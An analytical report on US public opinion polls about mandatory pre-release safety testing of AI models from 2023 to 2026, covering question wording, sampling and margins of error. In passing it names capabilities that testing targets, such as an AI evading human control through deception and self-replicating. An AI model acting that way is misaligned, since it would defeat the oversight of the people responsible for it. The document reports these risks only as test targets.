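# US public support for mandatory safety testing of AI models before release, 2023 to 2025

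## What a testing requirement is and how to read the polls on it

Pre-release safety testing means checking an AI model for dangerous abilities or faults before the public can use it. Since 2023 pollsters have asked Americans whether AI companies should have to do this testing, and most polls find majorities of about 60% to 80% in favor. The polls are harder to compare than that range suggests. Some describe a company's promise to test, while others describe a legal duty, an outside audit, or a rule that keeps a model off the market until a public body has approved it. Some pollsters also interview all adults, while others interview only voters.

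Much of the testing in question is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a model misbehave. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined red-teaming as a structured search for flaws, often done in a controlled setting with the developer. The order's examples of dangerous abilities were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

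Poll questions rarely specify what the tests should look for. A respondent who backs "safety testing" may be thinking of bioweapons or of what a chatbot tells a child, and many are probably thinking of both. *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*, from the Institute for Family Studies, a family-policy think tank, listed 11 kinds of harm in May 2026, and majorities of voters wanted models evaluated for every one.

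### Promise, duty, audit, approval

A company's promise to test creates no legal duty. In July 2023 seven companies promised internal and external testing before release, partly by independent experts, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a commentary by the law firm WilmerHale, pointed out that the companies named no common tests or benchmarks, so each company could decide what counted as testing. In Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023), a poll taken three days after the announcement, 77% supported companies making the testing commitment.

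A testing mandate makes the promise a legal duty. When Ipsos asked about that separately, 71% agreed that Congress should write the commitments into law. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing in September 2026, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). But a law could require a company to run tests and still let the company release a model that does badly. The Biden order did less than that. Its testing clause made companies report their results but set no score for a model to reach. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) carries a correction because it first said the order included independent tests by the government.

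An independent audit is an examination by experts who do not work for the developer. It can be voluntary or compulsory, and it need not come before release. The House draft described in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, so an audit could come months before or after a model's release. That September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), joined other organizations in asking Senate leaders for mandatory, independent audits. They objected that voluntary transparency extends only as far as the companies allow.

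The strictest rule is government approval, which means nobody may release a model until a public body certifies or passes it. People usually compare this to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) process for new drugs, which a maker can't sell until the agency approves them. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, did so in Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). A power to block releases is similar, except that the company can release its model unless the government steps in. Senate negotiators wanted such a power in September 2026, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

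Some poll questions blur these distinctions. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) lists a July 2023 question on whether advanced models should be "required to demonstrate safety before they are released". That could mean a testing mandate, if a company's own tests are enough, or something close to government approval, if a regulator has to be convinced. Another question in the same survey combined a license, a safety evaluation and an independent audit in one proposal, so the answers don't show which part supporters wanted.

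### What Washington did, 2023 to 2026

The White House announced the first commitments on July 21, 2023 (AP, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, 2023). They came from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only 32% of the Ipsos respondents that July were familiar with the news. Eight more companies made the same testing promise on September 12 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

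Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, under the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defense. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the most powerful models. At first, these were models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences. Until official testing guidance was issued, developers had to report any red-team results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, among other things. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). While Biden's order was in force, pollsters also asked about California's Senate Bill 1047 by name.

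The idea of a federal requirement came back in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) relayed a May 4 New York Times report that the administration was considering government oversight of models before release. (An Institute for Family Studies piece dates the news to April, apparently by mistake.) The administration was weighing several options, including a formal government review, but according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), some officials wanted the government to see new models first without having the power to stop them.

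Trump postponed signing an AI executive order planned for May 21, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. On June 2 he signed a narrower order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other partners get them, and it states that it authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The May draft had already ruled out such a requirement, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Respondents to the Institute for Family Studies' May 7 poll on the White House's vetting plan were therefore judging a stricter idea that the White House dropped within weeks.

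On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of the biggest AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). The companies agreed to robust internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Accounts differ on what the auditor would examine. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the auditor would check whether the company's controls work. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditor would check whether the AI systems work as their designers intended, which is much closer to testing a model. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text left open the possibility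 of writing the steps into law later.

Quinnipiac University released a poll on AI safety the next day, but its interviews had ended on September 27, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), so no respondent was reacting to the accord. Federal testing requirements were still at the drafting stage in November. Democrats, who had just won both chambers of Congress, were preparing bills to require independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Three House members from both parties published an outline of AI safety legislation on November 19, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

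### The pollsters

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) commissions many of the polls that ask about testing directly. AI Impacts describes it as a pro-caution advocacy organization, while AIPI calls itself an independent research organization. Its director, Daniel Colson, separately runs a lobbying nonprofit, the AI Policy Network. Because AIPI has an interest in the answers, the exact wording of its questions deserves attention, but that interest is not a reason to discard its results.

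YouGov is a British company that surveys people online from its own opt-in panel, for AIPI and many other clients. Ipsos, founded in France in 1975, runs both opt-in polls and a randomly recruited panel called KnowledgePanel, so an Ipsos poll may use either kind of sample. Gallup has polled Americans since the 1930s and now does much of its work through a randomly recruited panel. Pew Research Center (2023) names The Pew Charitable Trusts as its parent and main funder. Quinnipiac, in Connecticut, polls by telephone. Unlike the others, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives respondents a briefing and arguments for and against a proposal before asking their view, a method known as a public consultation survey.

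### Who is in the sample

"Adults" means everyone aged 18 or over. Registered voters are adults on the electoral rolls, or who say they are. Likely voters are the people a pollster expects to vote, usually based on their past voting and stated plans, and they tend to be older than adults in general. Write-ups can mix up these groups. The Institute for Family Studies interviewed 1,000 Americans but reported the answers of voters, calling them both "Americans" and "voters".

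A probability sample is a random draw from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as a list of all home addresses or phone numbers. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys. Panel companies recruit them by offering money or rewards, according to OPRE (2024), a US government research office. The pollster then weights the answers so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age and education.

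Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three opt-in sources with three probability panels. In the summer of 2021, researchers gave 29,937 adults from these sources the same questionnaire and checked the answers against government statistics in 77 categories, on matters like voting, health and work. The average error of the opt-in samples was twice that of the probability panels. No such benchmark exists for opinions about AI law, so the result is a reason for caution about opt-in polls but can't be used to correct them.

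### Margins of error

The margin of error allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. At the usual 95% confidence, the margin for a single percentage is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer, as a fraction, and n is the number of respondents. With 1,000 respondents and p = 0.5 it comes to ±3.1 percentage points, and with p = 0.7 to ±2.8. For a group inside the sample n is smaller and the margin wider: 300 Republicans in a poll of 1,000 have a margin of up to ±5.7. Results by group, or crosstabs, are therefore shakier than the topline, the result for the whole sample.

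For the difference between two separate polls the formula is

1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

If support rises from 70% to 74% between two polls of 1,000 people each, the margin of error for the change is ±3.9 points, so the rise is barely larger than the margin.

Weighting makes a poll less precise. If a sample has too few young men, weighting counts each one's answer more heavily, so the result depends more on which young men happened to respond. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with a "design effect", which for n respondents with weights w is n × Σw² / (Σw)². If half of 1,000 respondents have a weight of 1.5 and half have a weight of 0.5, the design effect is 1.25, and the poll is only as precise as an unweighted poll of 800. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. With a design effect of 1.5 in both polls, the margin for the change from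 70% to 74% becomes ±4.8 points, so chance alone could explain the rise.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) warns that the design effect can increase the margin of error substantially. Quinnipiac reported ±3.5 points for its 1,202 adults in September 2026, while the formula for a simple random sample gives ±2.8, a difference consistent with a design effect of about 1.5. Ipsos stated a design effect of 1.5 for its July 2023 poll and widened its interval from ±3.8 to ±5.3 points, more than the roughly ±4.7 it would get by multiplying by the square root of the design effect.

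Ipsos calls its figure a credibility interval because the margin of error assumes random selection, which an opt-in sample lacks. AAPOR's *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012) urges caution with such intervals for that reason. For an opt-in poll, the error given by the formulas above is best treated as a minimum, because it includes random variation but not bias in who joins the panel.

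Poll results also depend on the question. Within days of each other in July 2023, Ipsos found 77% support for companies committing to test and AIPI found 65% for requiring models to demonstrate safety. The results could differ without anyone changing their mind, because AIPI asked voters about a requirement after presenting brief arguments, while Ipsos asked adults about a commitment. Opposition was nearly the same (14% and 11%), and most of the gap in support came from a difference in how many people took neither side.

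Polls can show a trend only if they put the same question, not just a similar one, to comparable samples. In January 2023, Monmouth University found by phone that 55% favored a federal agency regulating AI much as the FDA regulates drugs. In April, the research group Rethink Priorities found 70% support for almost the same idea in an online poll. Opinion may have shifted in those three months, when ChatGPT was new, but the switch from phone to online could also have caused the difference. We can't tell which from these two polls.

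## Support when testing is the only proposal on offer

Since July 2023, pollsters have asked Americans support-or-oppose questions about testing, which describe one proposal and ask whether the respondent favors it. They have found support ranging from 59% to 89%. Much of that spread comes from how many respondents took neither side rather than how many objected. In one poll 24% took neither side, and in another nobody did because the pollster didn't offer that option.

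### July 2023

YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters online for AIPI from July 18 to 21, 2023. After reading brief arguments, 65% supported requiring that advanced models be shown to be safe before release, 11% opposed it and 24% took neither side. For the combined proposal of a license, a safety evaluation and an independent audit, 64% were in favor, 13% were against and 23% took neither side.

A one-point difference is well within the poll's margin of error of ±3.3 points, so including the license and the audit did not measurably reduce support. Voters may have wanted all three measures, or they may have noticed that the policy was about safety and not weighed the details. They weren't simply agreeing to everything, though, since support was 76% for making AI-generated images carry proof of their origin but only 56% for regulating the supply chain of specialized chips. Licensing was also popular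 by itself. In an Ipsos poll of 1,120 adults that April, 74% supported requiring AI developers to get a license or certification, and 12% opposed it.

Ipsos asked 1,000 adults on July 24 about eight commitments by AI companies. The most popular was "internal and external security testing before their release", with 77% in support, 14% opposed and 9% undecided. The word "security" may have narrowed the question a little, because it suggests protection against hackers more than checks on what a model tells its users.

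Respondents supported having Congress write the commitments into law by 71% to 16%. The 71% matches the average support for the eight commitments, all of which the question covered. It is lower than the 77% for testing because several of the other commitments were less popular. There is no sign here that legal force put people off. Many had a reason to want it, since 42% did not trust the companies to keep their commitments, compared with 48% who did.

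### October 2023 to September 2025

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* was a British government project ahead of the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Deltapoll surveyed adults in nine countries online from October 9 to 13, including 1,126 in the United States. Most respondents in every country agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to ensure it is safe. Agreement ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore. The American figure fell somewhere in that range, which is consistent with the July polls but too wide to add much to them. Deltapoll also didn't ask about a law, and a respondent could agree that experts should test AI without wanting to make companies submit to it.

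YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) reports a March 2024 survey of 1,043 adult citizens on whether Congress should require companies to audit their algorithms regularly for bias and discrimination. Support was 73%, with 12% opposed and 15% not sure. This result is related to support for mandatory safety testing before release but doesn't measure it, because the audits could take place long after release and bias is a narrower concern than safety.

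The Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), conducted for the advocacy group Demand Progress, included a question much closer to AIPI's from 2023. It asked whether AI companies should be "required to prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". Of 2,000 adults interviewed online from September 6 to 11, 2025, 76% said yes, 12% said no and 12% were unsure. Among the 1,700 registered voters, the figures were 79%, 10% and 10%. Under this wording, as under AIPI's "demonstrate safety", companies would have to show that their systems are safe, not just run some tests.

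Support among Bullfinch's registered voters was 14 points higher than among AIPI's voters two years earlier, but opposition was only one point lower. Nearly all the difference is in the undecided share, which was 24% for AIPI and 10% for Bullfinch. The format could easily account for that, since Bullfinch asked a short yes-or-no question with no arguments to weigh. In Bullfinch's published results, the question just before it is about whether people could soon use AI in dangerous ways, and its examples include biological weapons and blackmail. If respondents saw the questions in that order, those dangers were fresh in their minds when they reached the safety question.

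### The 2026 polls

On June 10 and 11, AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters three support-or-oppose questions about testing, each with an argument for and an argument against (*AI Toplines*, 2026).

The most popular proposal was a bill in Congress that would make companies test the most powerful AI systems before releasing them to the public. Respondents supported it by 71% to 13%, with 16% not sure. A White House plan for a more formal safety review before release had 65% in support and 19% opposed, with 15% not sure. Support was lowest, at 59%, for having government experts test advanced models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons; 23% were opposed and 18% were not sure.

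A month earlier, the Institute for Family Studies had found far less opposition. In its YouGov poll of May 7, 82% of voters supported the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety, 4% opposed it and 14% were neutral. The institute reported this in its headline as "20 to 1", but the ratio is unstable because the opposition figure is so small. Even with 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on 4% is about ±1.2 points, so the true ratio could be anything from about 16 to 1 to 29 to 1, before any allowance for weighting. The "neutral" option may also have kept the opposition figure down, because it suits someone who understands the plan and has mild doubts about it better than "not sure" would.

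Support was highest in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), for a proposal to require AI companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". Verasight, a polling company founded by academic researchers, interviewed 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19. Its July summary, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), reports 89% in support (53% strongly) and 11% opposed. A requirement to publish safety testing results had equally high support.

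Verasight let respondents answer these questions only with "strongly support", "support", "oppose" or "strongly oppose", with no "not sure" option. Many people did choose an option like that where the same survey offered one. Asked whether AI companies' own proposals for regulation are meant to protect the public, 33% said they weren't sure or couldn't say. Asked whether the government or Anthropic is the better judge of a model's safety, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. On independent review, some of the 89% would surely have chosen a similar answer had it been offered.

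### Support among people with an opinion

One way to make these polls more comparable is to leave out everyone who took no side. If S is the percentage in support and O the percentage opposed, support among people with an opinion is

S / (S + O)

AIPI's July 2023 result of 65% to 11% becomes 86% (65 / 76) when undecided respondents are left out. Ipsos' 77% to 14% and AIPI's June 2026 result of 71% to 13% both become 85%. Verasight's figure stays at 89% because it had no undecided respondents. The calculation narrows the gap between the highest and lowest of these four results from 24 points to four.

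| Poll | Proposal | Support | Oppose | Neither | Support among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 2023 | Demonstrate safety before release | 65% | 11% | 24% | 86% |
| AIPI, July 2023 | License, evaluation and audit | 64% | 13% | 23% | 83% |
| Ipsos, July 2023 | Companies commit to testing | 77% | 14% | 9% | 85% |
| Ipsos, July 2023 | Congress makes the commitments law | 71% | 16% | 13% | 82% |
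| Bullfinch Group, September 2025, adults | Prove systems safe before release | 76% | 12% | 12% | 86% |
| Institute for Family Studies, May 2026 | White House vetting | 82% | 4% | 14% | 95% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Mandatory testing bill | 71% | 13% | 16% | 85% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Formal review process | 65% | 19% | 15% | 77% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | National security testing by government experts | 59% | 23% | 18% | 72% |
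| Verasight, June 2026 | Independent review before deployment | 89% | 11% | Not offered | 89% |

Seven of the ten results fall between 82% and 89%. The Institute for Family Studies result is above that range, probably in part because of the "neutral" answer. Its question also tied the vetting to the White House, which may have raised support among Trump voters, 90% of whom were in favor. The results of AIPI's two other questions from June 2026 are below the range.

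The calculation treats undecided people as if they would split like everyone else, but they may not. In July 2023, AIPI also asked about having a federal agency regulate the use of AI. In that poll, 56% were in support and 14% were opposed, which is 80% support among people with an opinion. That September, the polling firm SSRS asked 1,006 adults nearly the same question for Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023), but with "support" and "oppose" as the only answers. This time 62% were in support and 38% were opposed. Support was six points higher than in AIPI's poll, and opposition was 24 points higher.

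The two samples differed, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. But a poll from the same month by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, supports the same conclusion. According to AI Impacts, it found that likely voters favored a dedicated federal AI agency by 62% to 27%. That is the same level of support as in the Vanderbilt poll, with 11 points less opposition. This suggests that people who are unsure about a new agency tend to oppose it when they have to choose.

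Verasight's result suggests that people without a firm view would not also say no to testing. In AIPI's poll, a week before Verasight's, 71% supported the testing bill and 16% were not sure. Even if every unsure voter had supported the bill, support would have reached only 87%, two points below the 89% Verasight found for independent review. The polls differ in other ways that probably raised Verasight's number, since AIPI gave respondents an argument against the bill and described a different proposal. Still, 89% would be hard to reach unless most people without a firm view lean toward testing. To someone who knows little about AI, checking a product before it goes on sale may seem more cautious than setting up a new agency.

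The last column of the table is useful for comparing polls, but it shouldn't be quoted as the share of Americans who want testing. For AIPI's 2026 bill, that share is between 71% and 87%, depending on how undecided voters would answer if pressed, and sampling error widens the range.

### Why national security testing gets less support

Support in AIPI's question on national security testing remains low, at 72%, even when undecided respondents are excluded. Opposition, at 23%, is the highest in the table.

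The choice of tester is a likelier reason for the lower support than the subject of the tests, since 88% of voters in the Institute for Family Studies poll wanted AI systems evaluated for national security. AIPI described government experts examining private companies' models and asked whether respondents supported or opposed "government safety testing". Under the bill in Congress, by contrast, the companies would conduct the tests. AIPI's respondents read a warning about government power in both cases, but the warning is stronger when the government does the testing.

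The British survey found a similar gap, with 76% agreeing that independent experts should test powerful AI but only 62% supporting a government-backed safety institute doing it. Verasight's respondents were also less supportive of letting the federal government block a risky system (81%) than of independent review. In a March 2024 YouGov poll, only 26% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Trust in technology companies to develop AI responsibly was almost as low, at 28%, which may be why outside experts get more support. Who ran the government also seemed to matter in June 2026, when Democrats were more likely than Republicans to oppose AIPI's proposal.

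The Institute for Family Studies found only 4% opposed to vetting by the White House, so distrust of government isn't a complete explanation. The order of AIPI's questions may have contributed. If respondents saw the questions in their published order, national security testing was the first AI policy they considered, straight after several questions about Trump and Biden. By the time they reached the testing bill, they had answered 20 questions about AI, many of which mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

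The question right after the bill was about giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced models, a permanent basis in law. Support was 64% and opposition 17%, or 79% support among people with an opinion. That was seven points higher than for the national security question near the start of the survey, which also involved government testing, but lower than the bill's 85%. The government's role and the order of the questions could both have affected support, but the wordings differ in too many other ways to say how much each contributed.

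### From 65% to 71%

AIPI's two main results, 65% in July 2023 and 71% in June 2026, look like a rise in support for mandatory testing. Chance probably isn't the whole reason for the difference. AIPI's stated margins of error, ±3.3 and ±4.2 points, shrink to about ±3.1 and ±3.8 at 65% and 71%, so the margin for the change is

√(3.1² + 3.8²) = ±4.9 points

The six-point difference is a little larger than the margin of error. But both samples were opt-in, so the real uncertainty is at least that large, and AIPI changed nearly everything about the poll between the two dates.

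The first difference is the wording. The 2023 proposal, as AI Impacts records it, was for "any advanced AI model" to "demonstrate safety". The 2026 bill would require less, making companies "conduct safety tests" only on the most powerful systems. It also named a specific danger, that "bad actors" might turn AI into a weapon, and the supporters described in the question mentioned foreign adversaries. Someone who thought the 2023 proposal went too far could reasonably accept the 2026 one.

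The population surveyed also changed, from voters to likely voters. Older Americans support testing more, so if the later sample was older, measured support could have risen without anyone changing their mind.

The change of panel is a smaller worry. YouGov drew the 2023 sample from its own panel, while the 2026 respondents came through Cint Exchange, a supplier of opt-in web panels. According to AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AIPI had YouGov repeat a set of its questions in 2023, with identical wording and the same target population, and the results "tracked closely". That is some reassurance that AIPI's method and YouGov's give similar answers. But AIPI gives no figures for the comparison, and a check from 2023 can't show that the panels still matched in 2026, or correct for a change in wording or population.

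For these reasons, the change from 65% to 71% doesn't count as a rise in support. The other figures don't look like growing support either. Opposition went up slightly, from 11% to 13%, while the share on neither side fell from 24% to 16%. Among people with an opinion, support was 86% in 2023 and 85% in 2026. If anything changed, more people took a side, and they split in roughly the same proportions as before.

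AIPI's polls on the government's testing office show a similar pattern over a shorter period. In January 2025, AIPI (2025) asked 1,228 people online about authorizing the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, through legislation, and 56% were in favor, 12% against and 32% not sure. When AIPI asked about CAISI in June 2026, 64% were in favor, 17% against and 20% not sure. This comparison is rough too, because the later question included arguments for and against, and the office had a new name and a somewhat different job. Support was eight points higher and opposition five points higher, so support among people with an opinion went from 82% to 79%.

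## Support when testing competes with another policy

When pollsters ask whether people support or oppose a policy, respondents have to imagine what would happen without it. In a forced-choice question, pollsters state the alternative and ask respondents to pick between the two, though they often allow "not sure" as an answer. The result measures preference for one policy over another, so it can be higher or lower than support for the same policy on its own.

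Support for mandatory testing tends to be higher when the alternative is unattractive. Someone with doubts about a testing law may oppose it when it is the only proposal but still choose it over having no rules. Support tends to be lower when respondents like both options. In AIPI's *Generic Toplines* (2026), a January 2026 poll of closely contested House districts, 76% supported a bill that would require companies to test powerful models before release, and 58% supported a bill that would reduce legal liability for companies that test voluntarily. Those figures add up to 134%, so at least 34% of respondents must have supported both bills. If those respondents had been forced to choose, some would have given up the mandate.

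Support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternative offered. In June 2026, AIPI asked likely voters to choose between keeping new data centers out of their community and allowing them with no AI-specific regulation, and 57% chose to keep them out. When the alternative was allowing data centers with guardrails on their AI systems, 38% chose to keep them out, even though that option was worded the same way.

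Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, which YouGov counts among the main concerns in survey design. Forced choices avoid this problem because they have no "agree" option. But the pollster has to describe both policies, and Pew Research Center warns that the descriptions can influence the answers, as can the number and order of the options. In late June 2024, AIPI offered a choice between "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" and "taking a careful controlled approach", which meant keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. According to TIME, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the careful approach, which is unsurprising given how the question described it.

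### Mandatory safety measures or no regulation

AIPI has repeatedly asked people to choose between mandatory safety measures and no regulation. Under "no regulation", the companies that make AI models "would not face additional regulation", and users would be responsible for any illegal activity. The other option has always included mandatory safety measures, but AIPI has changed what else it includes.

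In June 2024, the option to mandate safety measures allowed the release of new models only after "a government oversight board certifies" that companies have accounted for extreme risks, according to AIPI's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*. The January 2025 version, which AIPI called "safety mandates", had the same condition in nearly the same words.

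By January 2026, AIPI had renamed the option "regulatory guardrails". Companies would still be "mandated to implement safety measures and security standards", but instead of needing the board's certification, models "would have to incorporate guardrails to address extreme risks". AIPI kept bioweapons as an example of those risks but replaced cyberattacks with AI evading human control. It used this version again in February and June.

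The table shows results for all three AIPI pairings: safety measures against no regulation, safety measures against a ban on more powerful AI, and the ban against no regulation. The last figure in each cell is the share who were not sure.

| Poll | Certification before release? | Safety measures / no regulation / not sure | Safety measures / ban / not sure | Ban / no regulation / not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
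| June 2024, voters | Yes | 80%, alternative unclear | Not reported | Not reported |
| January 2025, national | Yes | 73 / 7 / 20 | 58 / 20 / 22 | 48 / 18 / 34 |
| January 2026, House districts | No | 81 / 8 / 11 | 64 / 22 / 14 | 62 / 20 / 18 |
| February 2026, Senate states | No | 81 / 6 / 14 | 59 / 24 / 17 | 60 / 15 / 24 |
| June 2026, likely voters | No | 78 / 8 / 14 | 66 / 21 / 13 | 63 / 17 / 19 |

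The two polls from early 2026 were not national. According to AIPI's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), they covered 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races.

The 2026 question dropped the certification, so its results aren't directly comparable with those from 2024 and January 2025, when respondents were judging a form of government approval. The 2026 version sets no condition for releasing a model and doesn't mention tests. A company might well have to test a model to show that its guardrails work, but respondents would have to infer that. The rise from 73% to 81% therefore doesn't show that support for government approval or testing grew.

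It's also hard to tell whether the certification had reduced support for the option. The share choosing no regulation was 7% with it and 6% to 8% without it, so dropping it doesn't seem to have won over people who wanted no rules. Dropping it may have reassured some who were unsure, since the undecided share fell from 20% to between 11% and 14%.

A change in who was polled could have had the same effect. AIPI described its January 2025 sample only as "respondents", but interviewed likely voters in 2026. In AIPI's *Crosstabs Senate* (2026), the February poll, over 80% of both Trump and Harris voters chose guardrails. Among everyone else, a group that includes people who didn't vote in 2024, 61% chose guardrails and 33% were not sure. So a sample with more nonvoters would probably have lower support and more undecided respondents, as the January 2025 sample did.

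Among people with an opinion, 91% chose the safety measures in January 2025, 91% in the House districts, 93% in the Senate states and 91% in June 2026. By this measure, support was roughly steady, so there was no recovery to explain.

### The 80% from June 2024

The June 2024 result is the hardest to interpret. AIPI presented 1,481 voters with "four high level approaches" to AI policy, ranging from a pause to free development. It reported that 80% preferred the approach with safety measures and certification, and that 24% preferred to let companies regulate themselves. These figures add up to 104%, more than rounding can explain, so they can't both be shares of one choice.

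AIPI probably offered the approaches in pairs in 2024, as it did seven months later, in January 2025. In the later poll, 7% chose no regulation over safety mandates, and 18% chose it over a ban. The 24% from 2024 could likewise be the share who chose self-regulation over a pause. AIPI's release doesn't list the pairs, but it contrasts the mandate with "allowing AI companies to self-regulate", which suggests that self-regulation was the alternative when 80% chose the mandate. If so, the comparable figure from January 2025 is the 73% who preferred safety mandates to no regulation. If the alternative was a pause, the closest later figure is the 58% who preferred safety mandates to a ban.

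The same respondents were much less supportive of a related proposal presented on its own. Robertson (2024), in *Voters like the Senate's AI 'road map,' with an asterisk*, reported that just over half supported federal funding to safety test advanced AI systems and 16% opposed it. The question format is only one possible reason for the gap, since publicly funding tests differs from requiring companies to act safely.

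### Could chance explain the changes?

Suppose the 80% and the 73% do come from the same pairing. AIPI's stated margins of error, ±5.0 points in June 2024 and ±3.5 in January 2025, shrink to about ±4.0 and ±3.1 at those levels of support. The margin for the change is

√(4.0² + 3.1²) = ±5.1 points

The seven-point fall is larger than that. It is also larger than the ±6.1 points that the stated margins give without any adjustment.

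The 2024 poll's margin of error is unusually wide for a sample of 1,481. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of ±2.5 points. If weighting accounts for the difference, the design effect was about 3.9, and the poll was only as precise as a simple random sample of about 380 people.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but it may reflect how the polls treated undecided people rather than a change in opinion. AIPI doesn't report how many people were undecided on the 2024 question, or whether they could give that answer. In January 2025, 20% were not sure. If AIPI had made them choose and just over a third had picked safety mandates, support would have been 80% again.

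The recovery from 73% to 78% in June 2026 is only slightly larger than its margin of ±4.7 points. Because AIPI rounds its results to whole numbers, the actual difference between the two samples could be as small as four points, which is within that margin. The eight-point difference between January 2025 and the House districts is well outside its margin of ±3.6, but it compares a national sample with ten selected districts. Chance could explain the differences among the three 2026 results, which all come from questions with the guardrails wording.

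Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls* advises that two polls are almost never enough to measure a change in a race reliably, and that a pattern across several polls deserves more confidence. The clearest pattern here is that between 6% and 8% of respondents chose no regulation in all four polls from January 2025 to June 2026, even though the wording and sample changed.

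### The Demand Progress poll of November 2025

Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports that 78% of likely voters in a poll published that December thought large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy, while 6% thought they don't have enough. This result doesn't belong to this series, though the 78% to 6% split can make it look as if it does. AIPI didn't conduct the poll. According to Demand Progress' *Voters Want Jeffries & Schumer to Fight AI Deregulation* (2025), Tavern Research interviewed the 2,257 likely voters online on November 24 and 25.

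Another question in the poll is much more relevant. In response, 86% said developers should be "required to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models", 7% said developers should be allowed to decide for themselves whether their models are safe enough, and 8% were not sure. Unlike AIPI's guardrails option, this one sets a condition for release, but it doesn't specify who would check that a model meets the standards or whether they would have to test it.

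Support was probably so high partly because the alternative was to rely on the developers' own judgment, and 70% of the same respondents did not trust AI companies to give safety enough priority. If respondents saw the questions in their published order, they had just been asked about that trust and about the companies' influence. The word "minimum" also makes the standards sound modest, which may have raised support.

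Respondents were almost evenly split on regulation of business as a whole, with 45% more worried about too much government regulation and 44% about too little. On AI, 68% were more worried about too little and 21% about too much.

### What else is in the safety option

AIPI's guardrails option combines safety measures, security standards and protections against bioweapons and loss of control. A respondent who wants any one of these has a reason to choose it, even if they see little value in testing. When AIPI asked separately in June 2026 about requiring AI developers to have strong cybersecurity protections, 70% were in favor, almost the same as the 71% who supported the testing bill. An interest in security alone could have led many people to choose guardrails.

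The "no regulation" option also combines more than one policy, because it makes users responsible for illegal activity. In AIPI's House district poll, 68% supported holding AI companies legally responsible when people use their models to cause serious harm, and 15% opposed it. Those supporters had a reason to reject "no regulation" regardless of their views on safety standards.

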